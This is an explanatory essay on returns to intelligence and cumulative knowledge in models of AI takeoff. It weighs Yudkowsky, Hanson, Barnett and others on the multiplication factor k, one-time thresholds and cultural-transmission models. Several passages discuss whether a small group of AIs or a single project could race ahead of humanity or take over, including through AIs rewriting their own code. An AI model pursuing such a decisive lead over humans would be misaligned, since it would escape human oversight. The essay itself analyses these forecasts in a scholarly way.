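# Cumulative knowledge and the returns to intelligence in models of AI takeoff

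## What are returns to cognitive capability, and how does passed-on knowledge affect them?

Returns to cognitive capability are the extra results that follow when minds become more capable and everything else stays the same. Economists similarly ask how much one more unit of land or machinery brings in. These returns have become central to forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because a forecaster has to judge how much more a smarter machine would get done. Much of the discussion starts from the observation that humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees did not, although a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

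That comparison does not isolate the value of a better brain, because humans also have language and writing and are far more numerous. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), treats this as an accounting problem in which credit given to one factor, such as population size, cannot also go to another, such as writing or brains. An investor who knows only that a portfolio returned 20% has the same problem, because the more of that return came from stocks, the less can have come from bonds.

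Invented figures can show why it matters how much of human achievement came from better brains and how much from passed-on knowledge. Suppose humans achieve 10,000 times as much as chimpanzees. If better brains contributed a factor of 10, and language, writing and numbers contributed the other factor of 1,000, then a second, equally large improvement in brains might multiply achievement by another 10. If brains contributed the factor of 1,000 instead, the second improvement might multiply it by another 1,000. The Moon landing is equally consistent with both accounts, although their forecasts differ by a factor of 100.

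In practice, the effects of cognitive capability and passed-on knowledge depend on each other. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees with brain-to-brain links that transfer skills directly, and has an objector reply that they would probably still never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. Equally, no single human brain discovered electricity and put it to use. Returns to capability should therefore be measured at a given level of knowledge, and the best comparisons for this are between people who share a society. The mathematician John von Neumann had the same libraries as his colleagues and a brain less than twice the average size, yet Yudkowsky notes that his scientific output was well over twice the average. Greater capability clearly increases output when knowledge is roughly equal, but von Neumann is poor evidence for how much of that capability comes from brain size.

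*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2011 public debate in which the economist Robin Hanson argued the opposite side ("foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very fast). Hanson said that about 70% of world income pays for creatures that think, but that it is an open question how much of their usefulness comes from general thinking and how much from knowing many particular things. In his view, employees are valuable largely because they learned a job from other people. Yudkowsky answered that a firm that hired people with IQs thirty points lower and taught them the same job would probably slip in the rankings. That was a guess, and even if it is right, it shows only that learning a job takes ability, not how much that ability would be worth if there were no job to learn.

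### Terms

By the definition above, takeoff begins roughly when an AI does bookkeeping as well as a good human bookkeeper, and ends when AI is far better than the whole firm at bookkeeping and everything else.

Cognitive capability is what one mind can learn, work out and invent, as distinct from what its society already knows. If two people have to cook the same unfamiliar vegetable without a recipe, the one who makes a decent dinner has shown more cognitive capability. This definition is deliberately narrow. Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, and refers to smarter-than-human "agencies" so as to include well-coordinated groups. On that usage, a laboratory with a good library could count as more intelligent than the same laboratory without one, which would obscure how much of its success came from cognitive capability and how much from passed-on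 knowledge.

The knowledge stock is all the useful knowledge that a population holds and can pass on. For a family of cooks, it would be every dish that somebody can still make, plus the recipes in the family notebook. A cook adds to the stock by individual learning, which means finding something out for herself, as when she burns two loaves and works out that the oven runs hot. Her brother learns the same fact by social learning when she tells him. Cumulative culture is knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could work out alone. Bread is an example, since nobody starting from wild grass would develop milled flour, a live yeast culture and an oven within one lifetime.

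Transmission fidelity is the share of knowledge that passes from one learner or generation to the next. If a grandmother knows forty recipes and her children learn to make thirty of them, fidelity is 0.75. If the grandchildren learn equally well and invent no recipes of their own, they will know twenty-two or twenty-three. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay on what human evolution implies for AI, Pope describes human history in similar terms, with each generation passing on some fraction of what it learned, so that death destroys only part of the total.

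### Cognitive reinvestment and the factor k

Cognitive reinvestment means using the output of thinking to build more or better thinkers. AI companies already do some of this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic on the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Takeoff depends on whether each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

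Yudkowsky expresses this with a number from nuclear physics, the multiplication factor *k*. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron gives rise to. In the AI case it is the size of the next improvement relative to the last. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the reactor is an illustration and that no argument rests on the likeness. Take a first improvement worth 10 units, on whatever scale one likes, and let it feed three further rounds:

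| | Gain, k = 0.5 | Total | Gain, k = 1.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First improvement | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Round 1 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Round 2 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 47.5 |
| Round 3 | 1.25 | 18.75 | 33.75 | 81.25 |

With *k* = 0.5, the total never exceeds 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20, however many rounds follow. With *k* = 1.5, it grows without limit as long as *k* stays above 1. With *k* = 1, every round adds another 10.

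The factor gives growth per round, so a forecast also needs the generation time, or the length of a round. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006. At that value, the neutron level takes more than 1,100 rounds to double. It still doubled every two minutes, and was that slow only because the reaction could not sustain itself without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. Yudkowsky writes that if the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI research also has fast and slow rounds. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use improved software in its research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction, and a single large training run can take three months or more.

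Yudkowsky sketches a future for each range of *k*. If *k* is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". In his example, an AI that spends *w* units of work on improving itself gains only log(*w*). A million units yield a gain of 6 (in base-10 logarithms), and adding those 6 units to the million raises the result only to about 6.000003, so the process stops almost where it began. If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the world economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. If *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short, the result is the "explosion" that Yudkowsky expects. All three cases simplify by holding *k* constant. In practice, *k* falls as easy discoveries run out, and Yudkowsky allows that a large addition of computing power could raise an AI's *k* from below 1 to above 1.

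Passed-on knowledge complicates estimating *k* from history. For thousands of years, people have reinvested the proceeds of farming, science and computing in more people, better tools and a larger stock of knowledge, but, as Yudkowsky stresses, they could not use them to get bigger brains or faster neurons. Human growth rates therefore reflect a feedback loop in which minds stayed nearly constant. An AI developer can improve the mind as well, and we can't infer from those growth rates how much that adds.

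### Three routes by which knowledge enters a model

A modeller has to decide where in the loop the knowledge stock belongs. There are at least three options, and they can have opposing effects.

The most obvious effect of knowledge is that it raises what each mind can do. Yudkowsky observes that brain architectures have stayed essentially constant throughout known technological history. The eleventh century differs from the twenty-first mainly because of a long series of discoveries, each made by people who had learned of the earlier ones. Output per head rose enormously over that period, while cognitive capability barely changed. Anyone who models achievement as a function of cognitive capability alone will therefore attribute to capability gains that came from accumulated knowledge.

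Knowledge also changes how hard the next discovery is. Sometimes it makes the discovery easier, or makes it possible at all. Yudkowsky writes that inventing the transistor requires somebody to have already discovered electricity and passed the news on. But knowledge can also leave only harder discoveries to make, because the easy ones are already taken. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made, such as deleting duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Chan and colleagues cite the same pattern in computer hardware, farming and drug development, where keeping the rate of progress steady has taken substantially more research labour over time. Growth economists usually model only the net effect. In the model Tadepalli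 adapts, doubling the level of technology less than doubles the pace of further progress, so reinvestment sustains itself only if each round adds more research effort than is needed to offset the extra difficulty of the next.

The remaining, less familiar route is that the stock of knowledge affects which cognitive abilities are useful. Skill at imitation doesn't help when there is little to learn from others, so only individual learning is useful. But with a large stock of knowledge to draw on, someone who learns quickly from others and never invents anything can do better than a clever person who learns alone.

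The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so natural selection should enlarge it only while the benefit of extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If more thinking brought little benefit, the brain would shrink and the body would use the energy elsewhere. Brains grew over human evolution instead, and Yudkowsky infers that improvements in how the brain processes information made having more brain more valuable. It seems right that something did, but a growing stock of skills worth learning would have had the same effect, and nobody can distinguish the two causes by skull size.

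Models of AI research raise the same issue when they trade off the number of researchers against their quality. The standard growth model adds all researchers into one quantity of effort, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implausibly implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A chess match partially supports the objection. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a single game online against a team of over 50,000 people, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move and several strong young players coordinating them. Yudkowsky reports that the team played far above the level of its best individual member, but that Kasparov still won after sixty-two moves. The team's numbers helped it a lot, but not enough to win, though there are better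 ways than majority voting to pool what 5,000 people know.

### A short history

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas in the field, traces the idea of machines that design better machines to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who described them in 1959. Good named the idea an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, in which Yudkowsky already used the factor *k*. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper reframed the question as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment, and introduced the argument that learning to accumulate knowledge may be a one-time gain. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for a gradual takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of Yudkowsky and Christiano's later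 dispute, Christiano counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Tom Davidson later built a formal growth model around the supply of computing power, and the essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reviews it. Several models from 2025, including one by Daniel Eth and Davidson, take their equation for research from semi-endogenous growth theory, an economic theory in which ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds chance to the same equation. These models generally replace *k* with a returns parameter *r*, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Tadepalli's version, from October 2026, splits *r* into two parameters, one for the range of research tasks AI can perform and one for how much research it does with a given amount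 of computing power.

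## Is the ability to accumulate knowledge a threshold that can be crossed only once?

Some improvements bring a large gain only the first time. A village's first bridge lets it trade across the river, but a second bridge beside it adds much less. Under the heading "One-Time Gains", Yudkowsky asks whether learning to accumulate knowledge was such an improvement. He argues both sides in a long series of objections and replies, and gives his own opinion only at the end.

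Speech and writing let people build on each other's thinking across whole populations and over centuries. If no other inventions of this sort remain, Yudkowsky writes, the large returns to human intelligence may be "a mostly one-time affair". Minds could still get smarter, but they could not go from isolated to connected a second time. A forecaster who accepts this argument should not expect a mind as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees to bring an equally large jump in achievement.

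One objection is that people may be only just across the threshold. Humans can describe a skill to each other, but they can't transfer it in full. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of duplicate Einsteins who read each other's thoughts, and AIs could do roughly this by copying themselves and transferring what they have learned. Human conversation conveys far less, so humanity might be 1% of the way over the threshold rather than 99%.

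A less obvious reply is that even if people are only 1% of the way across this threshold, that 1% may have been worth more than the remaining 99% will be.

### A worked example

Yudkowsky supports this reply with a constant population of a hundred million, in a world where success depends on the largest amount of thinking that anyone manages to combine. He gives no formula, but a simple one that behaves as he describes is

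P = 1 + c(N − 1)

Here N is the number of minds, and each mind can build on all of its own work plus a share c of every other mind's work. P is the largest pool of combined labour, measured in units of one mind's work. This is an illustration, and nobody has measured c for a real population.

With N at 100 million, the formula gives:

| Share of others' work that each mind can use (c) | Largest pool | Further gain from perfect sharing |
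|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100,000,000 times |
| 0.03% | about 30,000 | about 3,300 times |
| 1% | about 1,000,000 | about 100 times |
| 10% | about 10,000,000 | about 10 times |
| 99% | about 99,000,000 | about 1.01 times |

Going from 0% to 1% multiplies the pool by a million. Going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by only 99.

Yudkowsky also compares populations of different sizes. A thousand minds that share 1% of their work have a pool of about 11, which beats a hundred million minds that share nothing, because their largest pool is still 1. But if the thousand minds share everything, their pool is only 1,000, far less than the pool of about a million that a hundred million minds have when they share 1%. A small group can therefore defeat a much larger population by being the first to share at all, but even perfect sharing may not be enough once the larger population shares a little. If this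 is a fair model, the human victory over other apes is a poor guide to what a small group of AIs could do against humanity.

The model is fair only under certain assumptions, as Yudkowsky acknowledges when he says that the result depends on the details. The most important assumption is that only the largest pool counts. This suits a problem like designing a Moon rocket, which a million people who each understand one part will never solve if they can't talk to each other. But for a task like picking berries, a hundred million people working alone will fill far more baskets than a thousand who coordinate well.

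The result also needs a very large population. Among a thousand minds, going from 0% to 1% multiplies the pool by 11, and going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by another 90, so the later improvement is more valuable. The first 1% matters more only when there are more than about 9,700 minds. Even in a huge population, the later improvement is more valuable if each person can learn from only a few thousand others. The formula assumes that everyone can learn from everyone else, which is generous even for people with libraries and far too generous for people who have only speech.

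Finally, the formula treats all minds as equally capable. If every mind instead does q times as much useful thinking, the pool becomes q times as large, so doubling q doubles the pool whether c is 0%, 1% or 99%. The threshold therefore doesn't change the returns to cognitive capability, but it does remove a reason for thinking they are enormous, since the millionfold gain came from c. This assumes that q and c are independent, which is doubtful. A more capable mind probably understands more of what others tell it, in which case increasing q would also raise c.

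### Noise, printing and how much is left

Yudkowsky has two answers to the claim about the first 1%, one of which returns to his nuclear reactor. He says that the example would be a bad model of a pile of uranium containing impurities that absorb neutrons, because any noise or inefficiency would blur its conclusion. He does not elaborate, but he probably means that losses compound when something passes through many steps. Suppose an idea goes through ten people in a row. If each passes on half of it, about a thousandth arrives. If each passes on 99%, about 90% arrives. Raising the share from half to 99% multiplies what arrives by more than 900, while the formula P = 1 + c(N − 1) leaves hardly anything to gain at that end of the scale. Whether the first 1% or the last few per cent matters most therefore depends on whether knowledge reaches its users directly or through a chain.

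His other answer is the printing press. Printing, and later the industrial revolution, seem to have brought returns well above those of writing or speech, which is hard to explain if accumulating knowledge was a one-time threshold. Defenders of the threshold can reply that once c is well above zero, the pool in the formula grows in proportion to it, so a press that raised c from 0.01% to 1% would have made the pool a hundred times larger. But then the gains come in instalments. On this account there is still a ceiling, but humanity did not reach it, or come close, when people learned to talk. How much printing contributed is a historical question.

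The right-hand column of the table shows why the exact position matters so much. In the formula, the gain already made multiplied by the gain still available equals the size of the population. So for a given population, the more of past human success is due to sharing, the less sharing can add in future. The remaining gain would also come from better sharing, not from smarter minds as such. AI could still make that gain if AIs can share better than people do. *How Smart Are Humans?* gives some weight to AI ending up as "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". A reply to the essay argues that if humans beat other animals mainly by passing on knowledge, AI should have a much larger advantage over humans, because it could share knowledge better.

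### A threshold of generality

Another version of the argument is about which ideas a mind can think about at all. Humans can grasp some ideas that chimpanzees can't represent, such as the number thirty-seven, which is Yudkowsky's example. Perhaps there is a level of general intelligence above which a mind can understand anything that is understandable. If humans have reached it, no further gain in generality is possible, and a "superintelligence" would differ from a human only in speed.

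Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) contains a "General Intelligence Theorem", according to which this threshold can be crossed only once. The theorem explains why Egan's imagined future has human-level minds on fast computers but no superintelligences. Yudkowsky traces the idea to a real result about computers. In the 1930s, Alan Turing described simple imaginary machines that read and write symbols on a tape, and showed that one of them, with the right instructions, can imitate all the others. According to the Church-Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Many other systems can do the same, including the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Once a system has crossed this threshold, no further improvement can widen the range of calculations it can carry out.

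Yudkowsky finds the argument from universal computation much weaker than the one from communication. Many people have tried to learn linear algebra and failed. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. They still wouldn't understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would. An immortal mouse could run the same simulation. Universal computation guarantees only that a system could eventually produce the right symbols, given unlimited time and tape. It does not guarantee that the system has useful ways of representing a problem or that it will finish within a century. Takeoff forecasts are mostly about speed, so a theorem that ignores time can't settle much about them.

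There is also room above the human level. Yudkowsky's candidate for a real threshold is a mind that can rewrite its own code to give itself suitable new concepts for almost any problem it meets. Humans are below that threshold. Someone could still claim that humans are 1% of the way across and that the first 1% brought most of the benefit, as it did with communication. But Yudkowsky thinks this is much harder to argue for generality, and the formula suggests why. When isolated minds begin to share, the millionfold gain comes from having a hundred million other minds to draw on. A mind that can suddenly grasp thirty-seven has no comparable group to draw on.

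The argument would still hold if there were an "end of science", in which a human level of abstraction is enough to understand every useful thing that physics allows. Yudkowsky observes that people can grasp all the future technologies they can imagine. He doesn't take this as strong evidence, and it seems weak, since nobody can list the technologies they can't imagine.

Some scientists doubt that there was any sharp threshold of generality between apes and people. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* describes a paper in which the neuroscientist Jessica Cantlon and a co-author reviewed earlier studies of simple tasks and found that people did better than animals on nearly all of them. Cantlon argues that small, incremental increases in processing power are enough to explain the major advances in human intelligence. If that is right, humans did not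 cross a line beyond which more generality stops helping, and there is no obvious reason for the returns to processing power to end at the human level. But a species that crossed a threshold and then improved in other ways would also be expected to do better at everything, so the finding shows that a threshold is unnecessary as an explanation but doesn't rule one out.

### Yudkowsky's own answer

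Together, the arguments imply that population size, knowledge sharing and a grasp of algebra explain most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and that bigger brains or better algorithms explain very little. If so, there is no reason to expect a better brain to give an AI a similar gain.

Yudkowsky accepts that humans have crossed some one-time thresholds, but he doubts that so young a species is already 99% of the way over one, and suggests 10% or 0.03% as alternatives. He is "extremely skeptical" that all the big thresholds are in the past. People can't expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code or carry out long chains of reasoning without error, and gaining any of these abilities might be another such threshold. He adds that every invention is a one-time gain in a sense, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but that inventions have kept coming and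 it would be odd to expect them to stop now.

The point about youth is not very convincing on its own, because a young species can already be near a limit. Yudkowsky makes a better argument in his 2008 debate with Hanson (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky). If any smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to start a technological civilisation, he writes, creatures at that lower level would be the ones having the discussion. Humans are therefore probably close to the minimum needed, at least in their brains. The argument is weaker evidence of where humans now stand on the scale of communication, because writing, printing and computer networks have since improved the sharing of knowledge without a comparable change in brains.

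Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody can easily confirm or refute a postulated one-time gain by looking at growth records. Those records therefore can't show whether more thresholds lie ahead, and the missing features he lists are only possible thresholds.

### From zero to one

The forecaster Matthew Barnett defended the one-time view in a comment on a 2021 exchange about takeoff between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff includes the claim that before anyone trains a very powerful AI, somebody else will train a slightly worse one. Yudkowsky replied that *Homo erectus* likewise came before modern humans and was slightly worse. Barnett responded that a better brain may not have been the main reason humans built a civilisation. He argued that they also needed to accumulate knowledge over generations, mainly through language, and that a clever animal without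 that ability might never have built one.

Barnett mostly agrees with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who gives culture the main credit for human success, but thinks brains matter too. In Barnett's view, individual humans are smarter than individual chimpanzees, and no culture would get ants to the Moon. Barnett attributes the suddenness of human success to cultural accumulation, calling it "a zero-to-one discontinuity". A lineage can go without it for a very long time, but a species that can do it even a little takes off soon afterwards. A slight increase in the speed of accumulation does not produce the same jump.

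Early humans built a culture separate from other animals, none of which was building one. An AI that learns slightly faster than people would instead have to compete with billions of people who are already accumulating knowledge. Barnett expects it to join their economy as one more input, like a brilliant professor or a worker who is easy to copy. It might greatly increase what the economy can produce, but it would not found its own technological civilisation within minutes. Under the formula, it would take about a million AIs of human ability, sharing perfectly and working entirely on their own, to match a hundred million people at 1% sharing.

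Barnett uses the researcher Katja Grace's definition of "discontinuity", in which an advance is discontinuous if it lands well above the level that past progress would have predicted. The size of the jump is the number of years it puts the advance ahead of the trend, so a machine that had been gaining 1 point a year and then gains 11 in a single year has jumped ahead by ten years. Another commenter complained that people often take the word in its mathematical sense, as a literal break in the curve, when those who predict a fast takeoff usually mean only that the curve may become extremely steep. Under either definition, Barnett's argument depends on the word "slightly". It works well if the first AI is a little better than people at accumulating knowledge, but poorly if it is a thousand times better. The argument therefore relies on Christiano's gradual progress as a premise and can't be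 independent evidence for it.

The replies in the thread mostly attack this premise. One commenter granted that the need to accumulate knowledge had held humans back, but saw no strong reason for it to hold back an AI, because the limits on humans are largely biological. People sleep, die, become less adaptable with age and can't run several copies of themselves, and the first industrial civilisation had no earlier example to learn from. A single AI might be able to accumulate knowledge that people need a whole civilisation to accumulate. The commenter concluded that the engine "hasn't stalled, and look how easy it is to speed up!" This is a strong reply to the idea that accumulation must always be slow, but a weaker one to Barnett's main point that people would also be using the same AI to speed themselves up.

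The same commenter estimated the delay between an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and one at the human level. *Homo erectus* appeared about 2 million years ago and life about 3.77 billion years ago. The same fraction of the 65 years since the founding of AI as a field is roughly twelve days. Yudkowsky approved of this as an imitation of his own view. The estimate is very weak evidence, because nothing suggests that AI research must divide its time in the same proportions as evolution did. Starting the calculation from the first primates instead of the first cells would have given a much longer delay.

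Another reply was that an AI would need so little from the rest of civilisation that Barnett's picture of it as an economic input would fail. On this view, the main obstacle to building something like molecular machines is research that needs no new observations, so a sufficiently intelligent reasoner could treat it as a logic puzzle. The conclusion seems right if the premise is true, but most of the dispute is about that premise.

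A reply from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, partly supports both sides. In an earlier comment that a participant quoted, Shah argued that humans needed social learning because their brains can't grow very large and their lives are short, and that AI, which has neither limit, might do better to focus on learning for itself. In the thread, Shah added that AI will in practice need social learning to use what humans already know. The first AIs to accumulate knowledge would therefore start with existing human knowledge and wouldn't need the million perfect sharers to catch up, but everyone else would start with the same knowledge.

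Barnett applied similar reasoning to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Someone had pointed out that revenue from such models stayed at zero for years, then rose soon after GPT-3 appeared. Barnett answered that every product's revenue does this when the product goes on sale, and that we learn little from the jump unless going from zero to one makes a qualitative difference. This rule is sensible, and both he and Yudkowsky think that going from no cumulative culture to some was a jump that mattered. They disagree about whether to expect more such jumps. Yudkowsky expects AI to make them, perhaps by rewriting its own code, and Barnett's argument can't rule them out because it concerns an ability that people already have.

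### Shared content and mental architecture

In 2008, Hanson made a different argument against expecting a sudden lead. In the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he divides a system into architecture, its most important and least modular features, and content, its many small, modular ones. In a kitchen, the architecture would be the position of the gas pipes and drains, and the content would be the pans and recipes. A cook can quickly borrow a recipe from a neighbour, but not the layout of the neighbour's drains.

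Hanson imagines many AI developers who follow common standards, exchange content and sell to real customers. If AIs get better mainly by accumulating good content, at a rate that depends mostly on how much content there already is, and architecture makes only a minor difference, the whole AI sector might grow very fast, but it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead of the others. To do so through architecture, a project would need a dense series of powerful insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough to take over the world. He had seen no sign of such a series in AI research, where he mostly found variations on a few old architectures in systems "starved for content".

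Hanson points out that useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not copy early humans' better brains, and the innovation could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited how far ahead the first people to have an idea can get. This argument is hardest for a believer in sudden takeoff to answer when it is combined with Barnett's. Together they attribute the early human lead to two causes, that nobody else was accumulating knowledge and that nobody else could copy the improvement. An AI project with rival laboratories would have neither advantage unless it could keep its improvements to itself.

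Hanson's favourite example was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and colleagues entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. The example is less convincing now than it was then. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules of thumb. According to Hanson, Lenat concluded from it that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc held almost no real knowledge. He proposed replacing all its English words with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess computer would play just as well, but Cyc would keep only a little logic and perhaps the ability to count. He also noted that a trainer can get a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order, but can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson answered that random symbols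 would ruin a human conversation too, and that computers already did many things that no one can train a chimpanzee to do.

In this exchange, Yudkowsky was right that content is useful only to the extent that the mind receiving it can use it, and that a store of sentences does not become knowledge just by getting bigger. But content may still be important once a system can learn. Modern language models depend heavily on both a general learning method and an enormous quantity of human writing. In the 2021 thread under Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion, a commenter called ESRogs said that the success of the transformer, the neural-network design behind these models, and of simply making models larger suggested Yudkowsky had been right that simple changes could improve performance on a wide variety of tasks. ESRogs thought it was less clear that one project would get ahead of the rest of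 the economy, because everyone else would be searching for the same improvements.

Hanson kept this view in later work. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Muehlhauser, he writes that humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture, which has "a plausible threshold effect" and so doesn't need much of a difference in brains. He also suggests that the difference at first only sped up innovation, without directly improving performance. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he reads the literature on human uniqueness as showing that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain. AI Impacts also lists what would change his mind, such as evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains. Such evidence would test his view more fairly than the growth records do, although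 a modest difference in brains could still have large effects if the threshold lay in the right place.

Even if Hanson is right about content, AIs as a group could still race ahead of people. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that this is much harder to argue against than AIs racing ahead of each other. Rival AI projects can trade improvements and stay roughly level. A person can read an AI's discoveries but can't install its better learning algorithm or its faster neurons, and in that respect would be in much the same position as the chimpanzee.

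## When does a population gain knowledge faster than it loses it?

A population accumulates knowledge only while it learns more than it forgets. Biologists and anthropologists have built mathematical models of this balance, and several include a threshold like the one Yudkowsky and Barnett debated informally. In different models, the threshold applies to the accuracy of copying, the number of people, or the ability to build on existing knowledge, and the returns to cognitive capability depend on which of these it is.

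### How long a skill survives

Suppose that each potter who knows a glaze tries to teach it to one apprentice, and that each attempt succeeds with probability p. Counting the first potter, an average of 1/(1 − p) people will ever know the glaze. That is ten people if p is 90%, twenty if it is 95% and a hundred if it is 99%.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on how suddenly AI might improve, uses the step from 90% to 95% to suggest that culture became much more useful quite abruptly as our ancestors made fewer copying errors. The arithmetic is right, but doubling the chain's length requires halving the error rate each time, from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%. If each halving took evolution as long as the one before, the chain would have doubled at regular intervals, with no sudden jump.

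A single line of teachers eventually ends because every step carries some risk of failure. But real learners usually have several people to learn from, so a population can keep skills that its members copy rather badly. For example, suppose an apprentice in a large town has a 60% chance of learning a glaze from any potter who knows it. If each apprentice has one teacher, the share of potters who know the glaze falls by 40% every generation until nobody knows it. If each has two teachers, chosen at random, the share settles at about 56%.

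In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) modelled how copying accuracy affects the survival of skills and found that small improvements can make a skill last far longer. They also argued, without modelling it, that people would then have more time to improve the skill or combine it with others. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) tested this argument by simulation.

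### What Lewis and Laland found

Each population in Lewis and Laland's simulations starts with two of the ten simple skills that somebody could invent from scratch, then goes through 5,000 events. In each event, the population invents one of the ten, combines two skills into a new one, modifies a skill or loses one. It tends to lose its less useful skills first. Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of the four kinds of event, which always added up to 1, and ran every combination ten times. They used the rate of loss to represent how accurately skills are copied, and did not simulate the copying itself.

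Culture accumulated only when losses made up at most half of all events, and it became much richer when their share fell from 50% to 40%. Taken alone, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of how numerous, complex and useful the skills were. The rates of combination and modification explained 30% and 10%. These percentages overlap because raising one probability lowers the others. Invention from scratch had no significant effect.

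The threshold of one half comes from how Lewis and Laland set up the simulation. If more than half of all events remove a skill and the others add at most one each, the number of skills will tend to fall. The threshold doesn't estimate how accurately real people need to copy, and Lewis and Laland note that there were no data on the copying accuracy of any species. Their ranking of the four processes is better supported. When they let the rates vary independently, the four strongest effects were still the loss rate or interactions that included it. But the model doesn't let anyone invent a complex and useful skill from scratch, so it couldn't have shown that lone geniuses matter.

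A low loss rate was also not enough for unlimited growth. Lewis and Laland show two sets of runs in which 40% of events are losses. In one set the number of skills levels off, and in the other it grows exponentially. They scaled time so that a culture with more skills goes through more events. The results probably differ because invention from scratch runs out after ten skills, and only combination and modification can then replace lost skills. Together, those two processes make up 30% of events in the first set and 50% in the second.

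### A minimal model of loss and gain

A simpler model makes the same distinction explicit. It is an illustration, and its figures do not describe any real population. If K is the knowledge stock of one generation, the next generation has

K(next) = fK + aK + i

Here f is transmission fidelity, the fraction of the stock of knowledge K that the next generation retains. The number a is discovery that builds on existing knowledge, as a fraction of K, and i is discovery from scratch. For a family of cooks, aK is the new dishes they get by varying and combining old ones, and i is the dishes they would have found without any family recipes.

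If f + a is below 1, the stock settles at i/(1 − f − a), where each generation discovers exactly as much as it forgets. If f + a is above 1, the stock grows without limit, at a rate that approaches f + a − 1 per generation. With i set to 1, the results are:

| Retained (f) | Discovery from existing knowledge (a) | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | Ceiling of 10 |
| 0.95 | 0 | Ceiling of 20 |
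| 0.99 | 0 | Ceiling of 100 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | Ceiling of 100 |
| 0.97 | 0.04 | Grows 1% a generation |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | Grows 3% a generation |
| 1.00 | 0.04 | Grows 4% a generation |

The accumulation threshold is at f + a = 1, which corresponds to *k* = 1 in Yudkowsky's account of reinvestment.

Once a population is past the threshold, better retention soon reaches its limit. The fraction of knowledge retained, f, cannot exceed 1, so if a = 0.04, improving schools or memory can never make knowledge grow faster than about 4% a generation. Any further acceleration has to come from a larger a, through better discovery or more minds, or from shorter generations. The model also leaves out a drawback of remembering everything. In Lewis and Laland's simulations, populations that modified skills often and rarely lost any ended up keeping many poor versions of them.

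This defines the one-time gain exactly, but the limit is on the growth rate, and small differences in growth rates compound. After 500 generations, a population that retains 99% has about 6,000 times as much knowledge as one that retains 97%.

The threshold in the equation is sharp, but a population that crosses it can still gain knowledge very gradually. Take two populations that start with no knowledge and have a = 0.04, one retaining 95% and the other 97%. After 69 generations, or roughly 1,700 years, the first has 50 units of knowledge and the second has 99. The first is halfway to its ceiling and the second will grow without limit, but someone who observed only those 1,700 years would just see that one population had about twice as much knowledge as the other. After 500 generations, the first has 99 units and the second has about 14,000.

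### Where cognitive capability enters

Greater cognitive capability could raise any of the three terms. Better learners misunderstand and forget less, which raises f. People who are better at seeing what can be done with existing knowledge raise a, and people who are better at working things out alone raise i.

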